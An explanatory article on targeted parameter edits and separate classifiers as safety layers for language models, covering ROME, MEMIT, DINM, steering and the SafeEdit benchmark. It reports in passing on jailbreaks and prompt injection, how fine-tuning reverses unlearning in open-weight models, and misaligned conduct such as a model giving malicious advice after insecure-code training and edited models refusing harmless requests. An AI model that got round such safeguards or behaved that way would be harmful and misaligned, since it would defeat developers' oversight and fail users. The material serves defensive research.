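# Targeted model edits and separate classifiers as safety layers for language models, and their limits

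## What do edits and classifiers add to safety training?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models. Before release, they train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This training fails often enough that developers add further safeguards. One is the targeted edit, which changes a small, chosen part of the model's stored numbers and is meant to alter one behaviour without affecting others. Another is the classifier, a separate system that scores text entering or leaving the model so that the operator can block text that scores too high.

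### Inside the model

The stored numbers are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Most are weights, each of which sets how strongly one small computing unit, or neuron, influences another. A training algorithm runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare. After training, the parameters stay fixed until somebody changes them.

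The neurons are arranged in layers. A prompt enters the first layer as rows of numbers, each layer transforms them and passes the result on, and the model picks the next word from the last layer's output. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. In an image network, early layers might respond to edges and deeper ones to whole faces. Language models build up abstract features in a similar way, so the activations can reflect a request's harmful meaning before the model has written anything. Unlike parameters, which are the same for every user, activations are specific to the text the model is processing at that moment.

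### How training teaches refusal

In pre-training, a language model learns from billions or trillions of examples and picks up a great deal of knowledge, including some that could help a person do harm. Developers then fine-tune the model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Both methods usually change parameters throughout the model.

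The simplest safety training method pairs harmful questions with refusals. Nobody could list every harmful question, so the method depends on refusal spreading to questions similar to those in the training set. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training step that makes refusal more likely for one harmful prompt also makes it more likely for prompts that the model processes in a similar way. The method works because harmful prompts closely resemble one another in this sense. But prompts that only look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, resemble them too, and the similarity stayed high throughout training. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

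*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault at the level of wording. Fine-tuning ties refusal to cues in the training questions, including harmless phrases that happened to occur in harmful questions. The study concerns excess refusals, but by the same logic, the model may well answer a harmful question that lacks the familiar cues.

### Where refusal training falls short

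Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, including many languages of the Global South.

People also look for gaps on purpose. A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting that gets a model, or the classifiers around it, to allow what they should block. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they collect or construct attacks and train the model to refuse them. They need examples of an attack before they can train against it, so they tend to lag behind attackers. One crowd-sourced exercise produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that one class of attack, prompt injection, succeeded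 about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. That figure covers models released up to mid-2025, and the rate was falling.

Fixing a problem through training can also take time. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 answered some users' messages about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. The company largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation in its app, and left the training fix to future releases. One case can't establish how long retraining usually takes, but it suggests that training fixes arrive with new model releases. One likely reason is that fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to its target, so a developer who retrains a model has a lot to test again. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned to write insecure code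 went on to give malicious advice on entirely different topics.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and training on preferences between answers, applying each to three models of eight or nine billion parameters. No method met all three of the study's criteria: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and refusal that small, targeted edits can still correct. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, how easily a later edit can correct a model's refusal seems to depend partly on how the developer trained the model to refuse.

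### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to grow a certain virus in a laboratory. An input classifier scores the question on its own. If the score is high, the operator can refuse outright or send the question to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, whose blocked biology questions go to Opus 5. A milder option is to add instructions to the system prompt that steer the model toward a safer answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives spam and malware as examples of where this can be used.

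If the question passes, the model processes it layer by layer, using its parameters. Fine-tuning may have made a refusal the most likely reply. An edit may have strengthened that tendency or suppressed the facts that a harmful answer would need. Researchers use the term unlearning when the aim is to remove particular knowledge from the model or stop the model from showing it. Some related methods leave the stored parameters unchanged. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that the operator can switch on or off, and a steering vector is a fixed vector that the operator adds to the activations while the model runs.

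At the same stage, a probe (a very small classifier) can score the model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

An output classifier scores the answer alone. It can do this while the model is still generating the answer, so the operator can stop it partway. Some answers look harmless when read without the prompt, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt.

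After that, the only remaining safeguard is later review. Anthropic's systems summarise conversations and analyse the summaries for patterns across an account, such as an automated influence campaign, that no single conversation would reveal. The company can then warn the user or close the account, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already received.

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. If refusal training and the classifiers each let through one harmful request in ten, and their failures were independent, only one request in a hundred would get past both. But a skilled attacker looks for a request on which all the layers fail.

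### Thresholds, errors and dual use

A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. The classifier can flag a harmless case, which is a false positive, or fail to flag a harmful one, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

Developers often publish the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this type refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19. The successor system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Because the flag rate includes correct blocks, it is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly blocked. It does not measure misses, the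 errors that safety teams fear most, which can be estimated only by testing with known harmful requests.

Some operators deliberately accept false positives, letting classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass. Anthropic calls this a safety margin in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, where the same knowledge or task serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) cites live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work in which scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom. The problem is sharper in computer security, because professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic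 wrote in July 2026 that their work is distinguished from a crime by who does it and under what authorisation. The text of a request is poor evidence of either. A more accurate classifier does not solve this problem, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests to Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Misuse is when a user employs a model for a bad purpose. Researchers call a model's tendency to behave badly without being asked misalignment, where it pursues a task in ways that both its developer and its user would reject. OpenAI gave an example in July 2026. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards,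 and then restored access under monitoring.

Which safety layers can help depends on whether a user is misusing the model or the model itself is misbehaving. In misuse, the harmful intention often shows in the prompt or in the exchange as a whole. When the model misbehaves, the prompt may be entirely innocent, so an input classifier would have nothing to detect. An output classifier for weapons questions would not flag an agent that oversteps its permissions halfway through a programming job. Edits and probes act on the model's own computation, so in principle they could address both problems. However, Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods of detecting deception from a model's internal computations lack robustness and reliability.

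Some harm fits neither description. A person in distress may talk to an assistant for hours with no ill intent, and the danger may emerge gradually, without any single message looking alarming. OpenAI announced changes for such cases in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

### The safeguards compared

| | Fine-tuning | Targeted edit | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
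| What it changes | Usually parameters throughout the model | A small, chosen set of parameters | Nothing in the model; it adds a separate system |
| Who can remove it | Anyone who holds the parameters and can retrain them | Anyone who holds the parameters and can retrain them | Whoever runs the model |
| How fast developers can update it | Often with the next model release | Potentially fast, since little changes, but side effects need testing | In weeks |
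| Extra cost per request | None | None once stored in the parameters; little for a steering vector | 23.7% more computing in *Constitutional Classifiers*; far less in later systems |

The clearest advantage of a classifier is that it can be repaired quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it on new data took "several weeks". Anthropic did not describe retraining Fable 5 itself in either case.

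Classifiers' main drawback used to be the compute they required. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues at first used about 50% more compute than the older design. They then built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. With probes added, compute use fell more than 40-fold. Applying these ratios to the older design's 23.7% overhead gives an overhead of about 1%, but this estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

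The benefits of a separate classifier depend on the company running the model on its own machines. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and a person who runs a private copy can leave the classifier out. An edit's main advantage for these models is that it is part of the parameters, so it is included in every copy. However, Bengio and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning, and they report that people with the skill to fine-tune can often undo direct changes to a model's internal concepts as well. Many users will have neither the skill nor a reason to try, but the developer cannot recall the parameters from those who do.

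## How does a targeted edit change a model's behaviour?

Researchers first developed targeted edits to correct facts, because retraining a large model to fix one outdated answer is expensive. Two methods from 2022, ROME and MEMIT, overwrite a stored fact by changing one or a few matrices. Both are locate-then-edit methods, which first find the parameters thought to carry a fact or behaviour and then change only those. Later work on harmful behaviour adopted this approach but had to change much of it.

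### Finding where a model stores a fact

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention moves information between the words of a text. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector, called the hidden state, which passes to the next layer.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these parts supplies a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. They then reran it with random noise added to the numbers that represent the subject's name. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored selected activations to their original values. If the right answer came back, those activations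 had probably helped carry the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the effect peaked in two places. One was the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name (a token is a word or piece of a word). In those middle layers, restoring the output of the feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject once it reaches the end of the name. In some cases an earlier word mattered most, such as "Mitsubishi" in a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

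### Rewriting one fact

A feed-forward network has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the hidden state into a longer vector, and the second turns that vector into the network's output. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a store of key-value pairs. The input vector is a key k that represents the subject, and the output vector v = Wk is a value that represents what the model recalls about that subject. To change a fact, ROME edits W so that one key k* returns a new value v*, while changing the values returned for other keys as little as possible.

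To get k*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. It finds v* by trial. An optimiser adjusts a candidate output vector until the model predicts the new answer, say Paris instead of Seattle, while a second term keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to what it was before. Neither step changes any parameters. The edit itself is a single formula:

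W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the edit should produce and the value W produces now. L points in the same direction as this gap, which sets the direction of the change to the output. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how much of L is added for each input. Its product with an incoming key is a single number that tends to be large for keys that resemble k*. The denominator scales L so that the edit adds exactly the missing amount for k*, making W′k* equal to v*.

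C summarises the other keys by adding up the products of each stored key and its own transpose. Nobody has a list of the keys a model acquired in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the row vector away from directions that are common among other keys, so the edit damages them less.

For example, suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The edited matrix W′ should return v* = (0, 1) for the key k* = (1, 0). W currently returns (1, 0) for this key, so L is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the row vector is (1, 0). W′ therefore has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

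W′ sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k*, so it still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). It overlaps with k* by 0.8, so the edit adds 0.8 times (−1, 1) to its output, even if that change was unintended.

An edit made with one harmful request has two limits as a safety measure: it does not affect the response to another harmful request whose key does not overlap with the first request's key, and it changes the response to any harmless request whose key overlaps with it.

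C can reduce the spillover onto common keys, but it can increase the spillover onto rare ones. Suppose C also counted the key (0.8, 0.6) nine times, as if it belonged to a subject that comes up often. The same edit would then move the output for that key only to about (0.61, 0.79), but it would move the output for the rarer key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to about (1.02, −0.02). With only two dimensions, there is little room to protect one key without affecting another. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but the formula still protects common keys more than rare ones.

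Researchers tested ROME by using it to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL. Every edit made the false answer more likely than the true one, and the change carried over to 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The edits also had some effect on neighbouring subjects, for which the true answer was the more likely one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before, whereas two competing methods turned Millikan into a medical scientist too. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change the name it gives when completing a sentence such as "Seattle's landmark is...".

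The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of one another. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits adds up. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied 10,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The model then gave the new answer in only 21.0% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

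Their own method, MEMIT, computes the change for a whole batch together:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys side by side, R holds the differences between the wanted and current values, and C₀ stands for the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets their weight. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. In the two-number example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

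MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. It starts with the lowest layer and has each one make up part of the remaining difference between the current and target activations. It recomputes the activations after each step because changing one layer alters the input to later ones. After 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases and still answered 26.6% of unrelated questions correctly.

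A safety team may not have the advantage of making all its edits in one batch, since it may patch harmful behaviours one after another as users report them. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT sequentially and found that the model's knowledge of facts about neighbouring subjects deteriorated steadily, although the model lost almost three times fewer of its earlier edits than with ROME.

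### Why a harmful behaviour is harder to edit than a fact

In an edit to the Space Needle's location, the subject's last token supplies the key and a one-word answer defines the value. A harmful request may have no clear subject and no one-word answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* that adversarial prompts often run over several sentences without a clear subject, and that an answer's harmfulness depends on its meaning in context, not on any single word. One of their test questions asks where to sell stolen art. When that question is inside a long role-play, it is unclear which token should supply the key. The value is also unclear, because a refusal can begin in many ways and has to remain a refusal for several sentences.

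*CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. This identifies a clear token when a sentence names one act, but a request framed as a story may contain no such phrase, or several.

Another problem is controlling which requests the edit affects. When editing facts, overlap between keys helps because a rephrased question usually names the same subject. Harmful requests have no common subject. A question about counterfeiting money shares almost nothing with one about intimidating a colleague, while a harmless question about aiming a slingshot may share a good deal with one about hurting somebody. An edit tied to subjects would therefore miss many harmful requests and affect some harmless ones. A safety edit needs to act at a place in the model where the activations separate harmful from harmless requests regardless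 of topic.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) accept the same distinction in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They write that fact editors target discrete associations, whereas detoxification (making a model stop giving harmful answers) concerns broad classes of behaviour. They know of only one editing method, proposed by Wang and colleagues, that has its own procedure for locating harmful behaviour.

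### DINM, an edit designed for harmful requests

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is named after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. It needs a single example with an adversarial prompt, an unsafe answer and a safe answer.

Wang and colleagues first choose a layer to edit. They run the safe and the unsafe answer through the model and pick the layer after which the two hidden states are furthest apart. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, this was layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test prompts and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. In Mistral 7B it was always the last layer.

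A large distance in a layer near the end of the model does not show that the layer causes the harmful answer. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so differences between any two texts may simply build up with depth. Wang and colleagues call their localisation relatively simple. Still, the choice of layer matters. When they edited a randomly chosen layer instead, the average rate of safe answers fell from 96.6% to 67.9% in Mistral and from 88.6% to 80.3% in Llama.

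DINM changes only the second feed-forward matrix in the chosen layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, and freezes everything else. Feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, so in a model with 32 layers this matrix holds roughly 1% of the total or less.

No formula gives the new matrix directly, because there is no single key and value to put into one. DINM adjusts the matrix by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, for ten steps. Each step reduces a loss with two parts:

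total loss = 0.1 × edit loss + protective loss

The edit loss is −log P(safe answer | adversarial prompt), which shrinks as the safe answer becomes more likely. The protective loss measures how far the edited model's predictions on an ordinary question have moved from the original model's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

The protective loss had little effect, probably because one ordinary question represents very little of what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues removed the loss, the average score on general tasks rose from 26.3 to 26.7 in Llama and fell from 21.7 to 20.9 in Mistral.

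Part of DINM's effect comes from the prompt rather than the edited parameters. The method appends a fixed sentence to every user's query, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable. With that sentence but no tuning, Llama's average rate of safe answers was 64.8%, compared with 88.6% for the full method.

Editing a model with one example can change its response to many other requests. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because different kinds of harmful prompt tend to activate the same region of the model. In their tests, an edit made with an offensive prompt also increased safe answers to prompts about physical harm. This fits the finding in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that training on one harmful prompt also affects similar ones, including harmless prompts that look harmful.

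Wang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases the source of harmful answers, while ordinary fine-tuning only bypasses it. They trained a small probe to score how toxic the matrix was. Fine-tuning left the score almost unchanged but shifted the activations that reach the matrix. DINM lowered the score by 2.72% and did not shift those activations.

This is weak evidence for erasure. DINM freezes every parameter before the matrix, so the activations reaching it cannot shift for a given text. The 2.72% reduction is also small compared with the change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical.

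DINM's new matrix processes every request, harmful or not. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show an edited model refusing to suggest food for a sick person. Their method, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix and tunes a copy, and a probe sends only prompts flagged as toxic through the copy. Because other prompts still use the original matrix, they could drop the protective loss.

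### Fine-tuning, adapters, subtraction and steering

DINM resembles the older, simpler approach of fine-tuning just one feed-forward network. One version, FT-L, comes from work on fact editing. When Meng and colleagues compared it with ROME, they limited the change in each GPT-2 XL parameter to 0.0005.

FT-L and its successor FT-M differ in how they train the model on the target text. According to *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), FT-L raises the probability of all the target's tokens in the model's prediction at the last token of the prompt. FT-M trains the model in the usual way, predicting each token of the answer from the text before it, and leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits Damien de Mijolla with proposing the change. It makes little difference for a one-word fact,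 but in a refusal several sentences long each word must follow from the ones before, so Dong and colleagues chose FT-M over FT-L for their tests.

Restricted fine-tuning is often said to learn the wording of an example instead of its content. In the ROME experiments, FT-L's edits carried over to 48.7% of rephrased prompts, about half of ROME's rate. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

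The weakness may come more from the training data than from fine-tuning itself, though. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) added 15 paraphrases and 20 unrelated facts for each fact it changed, and matched MEMIT on the same kind of false-fact test. This required a training set of 360,000 facts and more than two hours on eight graphics processors. A team that wants to change a harmful behaviour can usually generate varied examples, so this result weakens the case for elaborate localisation.

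That study trained a low-rank adapter, the most common type of adapter. It keeps a matrix W frozen and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W's effect, so an input x produces Wx + BAx. If W has 4,000 rows and columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000. The operator can also add BA to W itself, which makes the change permanent. ROME's update has the same form, with rank one, but ROME computes the column and row from a formula instead of training them.

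Another family of methods adds and subtracts whole sets of parameters. If fine-tuning on toxic text changes a model's parameters from θ to θ_toxic, the difference θ_toxic − θ represents what the model learned, and subtracting it from θ should make the model less toxic. But the toxic copy also learned useful skills, such as writing fluently and following instructions, and plain subtraction would remove some of those too. Ext-Sub, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, trains a second copy on helpful instructions and uses it to separate the harmful part of the difference from the useful part. Unlike DINM, Ext-Sub needs a full training set.

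To build a steering vector, researchers typically run the model on two sets of prompts, such as some it refuses and some it answers, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. They then add a multiple of the result to the hidden state at a chosen layer.

Unlike a matrix edit, a steering vector is the same for every input. In the two-number example, ROME adds (−1, 1) in proportion to how much a key overlaps with k*, so the key (0, 1) receives none of it. A steering vector of (−1, 1) would turn the output (0, 1) into (−1, 2). Steering toward refusal can therefore raise refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that it made Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, refuse 68% of harmless prompts. Conditional steering adds the vector only when a check on the prompt suggests harm, which helped on some models and failed on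 others. Both kinds of steering require the operator to run extra code for every request, and someone running a private copy can omit that code, just as they can omit a classifier.

### New methods in 2026

Several groups have since tried to change behaviours as selectively as a located edit changes facts, and to store the change in the parameters. Kasliwal and colleagues first look for the parts of the model that refusal depends on. They run a harmful prompt followed by the opening of a refusal, then the same prompt followed by the opening of a compliant answer. They move internal values from one run to the other to estimate how much each part of the feed-forward networks contributes to the difference. The highest-scoring parts form a mask that covers less than 5% of the parameters.

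They then fine-tune two copies of the model on harmful prompts, one toward refusing and one toward complying, and let only the parameters in the mask change. The difference between the copies, multiplied by a strength α, goes into the original:

θ′ = θ + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

Taking the difference should cancel out whatever both copies learned from the shared prompts. The researchers try values of α between 0.1 and 3 and keep one at which the model refuses many harmful prompts but fewer than 10% of harmless ones. The limit is 15% for health and legal advice, where harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart. They make a separate edit for each category of harm. On one model, combining two or three of these edits changed the results of each by only about two percentage points.

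Their study also tested the edit without the mask, in the same type of matrix, which helps show whether location matters. For prompts about crime, Llama 3.1 8B with the masked edit refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones. Without the mask, it refused 86.0% and 15.4%. But for hate speech, the same model refused about 1% of harmless prompts with or without the mask. Restricting the edit's location seems to help most where an unrestricted edit would also affect harmless prompts, and it isn't yet possible to predict where that will be.

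Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, use no training. They compare pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "explain how to make a bomb" and "explain how to make a model". Attention heads are units that each gather information from particular words, and those that attend much more to the changed word when it is harmful count as detection heads. The researchers also average the model's hidden states during refusals and during helpful answers, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction of refusal. Heads whose output points strongly in that direction are refusal heads, and feed-forward neurons that do the same are safety neurons.

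The edit multiplies the output weights of all three groups by chosen factors, which strengthens an existing refusal signal. Across six models of four to eight billion parameters, this raised the rate of safe answers under one type of automated attack from 43.2% to 69.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7 points. Because the edit only amplifies an existing signal, it will add little if the detection heads do not react to a disguised request.

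These studies place safety behaviour in different parts of the model. DINM selects the last few layers. Lu and colleagues' probe worked best between layers 10 and 15. Kasliwal and colleagues' mask is dense in the early layers and the final layer, and sparse in between. Chu and colleagues find detection heads mainly in the early and middle layers. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, since a layer where a probe can easily detect that a prompt is harmful is not necessarily the layer that produces the refusal. Because the findings differ, a phrase like "the toxic region" describes the result of one search more than an established part of a model.

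Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, work from the opposite side and weaken compliance. For one of their two targets, instructed lying, they take 25 general-knowledge questions and ask for false answers in one set of prompts and true answers in the other. For each number entering a matrix, they measure its average activity under both instructions, n_false and n_true. Each weight then receives the score

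score = |weight| × (n_false − n_true / r)

up to a constant factor. With their setting of r = 0.37, the score is positive only if the input is more than about 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a falsehood. The method selects the top 4% of weights in each matrix and multiplies them by a common factor, which can shrink them, delete them or reverse their sign. It requires no training and no sample answers, although the researchers still need test data to choose the factor.

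Editing against the other target, sexist answers given on instruction, cut their average rate across five models from 57.9% to 24.3%. The edit against lying also worked better on new prompt formats than a steering vector built from the same facts, with honest answers in 95.8% of cases compared with 83.4%. That comparison covers only single-turn prompts. In longer conversations, two of the four edited models lied more often than before the edit. The steering vector also acted on only one layer, while the edit acted on all of them, so the gap may be due to the number of layers rather than to editing weights.

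The edit's side effects partly indicate what it removes. On four models, it reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 percentage points, mostly because the models offered factual corrections instead. It did not change lying that arose from incentives in the situation rather than from an order to lie. In Llama, the edit against sexism made the model more honest when ordered to lie, although no prompts about lying were used to make the edit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues infer that part of what they weakened is a shared mechanism for following such orders.

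## How well do edits suppress harmful answers?

Much of the evidence on safety edits comes from SafeEdit, a set of test prompts that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 together with an editing method called DINM. In their tests, a DINM edit using a single example made two small models answer most harmful prompts safely. Later tests showed that many answers that count as safe in such tests are gibberish, and that the results depend heavily on the model, the number of edits and the language.

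### The 2024 results on SafeEdit

GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each of nine categories, 540 in total. Wang and colleagues combined these with 48 attack prompts, taken mostly from websites and earlier papers. An attack prompt is text placed around a question to push a model into answering it. Each combined item also has an unsafe answer and a refusal. They set aside 1,350 items for testing.

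The researchers used two main measures. Defence success is the share of edits after which the model responds safely to the prompt used for the edit. Defence generalisation is the share of safe answers to four other kinds of prompt: the same question without the attack prompt, the same question with a new attack prompt, a new question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt. The researchers used a classifier with about 97% accuracy to judge the answers. They reset the model after each edit, so the scores are averages over many copies of the model, each edited once.

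The table gives the percentage of safe answers for the unedited models, for FT-L (fine-tuning restricted to one feed-forward network) and for DINM.

| Test prompt | Llama 2 7B Chat: unedited | FT-L | DINM | Mistral 7B: unedited | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in the edit | 44.4 | 97.7 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Question alone | 84.3 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 99.2 |
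| New attack prompt | 22.0 | 47.5 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 50.9 | 95.0 |
| New question | 46.6 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 43.3 | 59.9 | 99.6 |
| Both new | 21.2 | 38.8 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 93.6 |

DINM raised the average rate of safe answers across the four generalisation tests from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral. In Llama, FT-L did as well as DINM when the attack prompt stayed the same, but much worse when it was new. FT-L seems to have taught the model to refuse a particular attack prompt more than to refuse harmful questions. DINM has some of the same weakness, since Llama still answered more than one in five prompts unsafely after the edit when the attack prompt was new.

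DINM edits the model and also appends a fixed sentence to every query, which a developer could do without the edit. When both the question and the attack prompt were new, the sentence helped more than the edit did. In Llama, the sentence alone produced safe answers in 55.3% of cases, the edit alone in 52.2%, and the two together in 77.5%. In Mistral, the figures were 74.8%, 60.6% and 93.6%.

Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with ordinary safety training on many examples. After a single DINM edit, Llama gave safe answers in 92.2% of cases, compared with 84.2% after training on preferences between answers and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning. DINM also did better in Mistral, but the two kinds of training cut that model's score on trivia questions from 51% to about 6% and 10%. A developer would be unlikely to accept a training run this damaging, so the comparison may overstate DINM's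 advantage.

DINM also had side effects. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually produced an apology and a statement that they had no opinions or biases. Wang and colleagues judged the overall loss of ability relatively minor, but noted that DINM tends to make models repeat themselves.

### Gibberish that counts as safe

Dong and colleagues started from that repetition in a study published in February 2026. They tested DINM and FT-M on six models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

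An edited model may appear safer only because it no longer writes meaningful text, an effect Dong and colleagues call pseudo-detoxification. In one of their examples, the prompt asks a "happy AI assistant" for a step-by-step plan to hack a cash machine. A successful edit would make the model refuse and explain why, but an edited model may instead write "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier passes this output because it contains nothing harmful.

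They first applied DINM at a fairly strong setting, with ten training steps and a learning rate of 0.0005 (the learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters). On 50 SafeEdit items, unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B wrote almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

Weaker edits did not solve the problem. The researchers tried five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001 and up to 15 steps. In Mistral-7B, high learning rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but made the output highly repetitive. At low rates, each extra step removed some unsafe answers and added some repetition. The improvement levelled off while many unsafe answers remained. The other models showed the same trade-off with both methods, except that Qwen2-7B stayed fluent under DINM.

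For the rest of the study, Dong and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a failure if it was either unsafe or repetitive, and chose the setting with the fewest failures for each model. For DINM, the best setting was two steps at a rate of 0.00005 in Mistral-7B, but 13 steps at ten times that rate in Qwen2-7B. Even with these settings, some of the English results were much worse than during tuning when the test set mixed 60 SafeEdit items with 40 from another benchmark, LinguaSafe.

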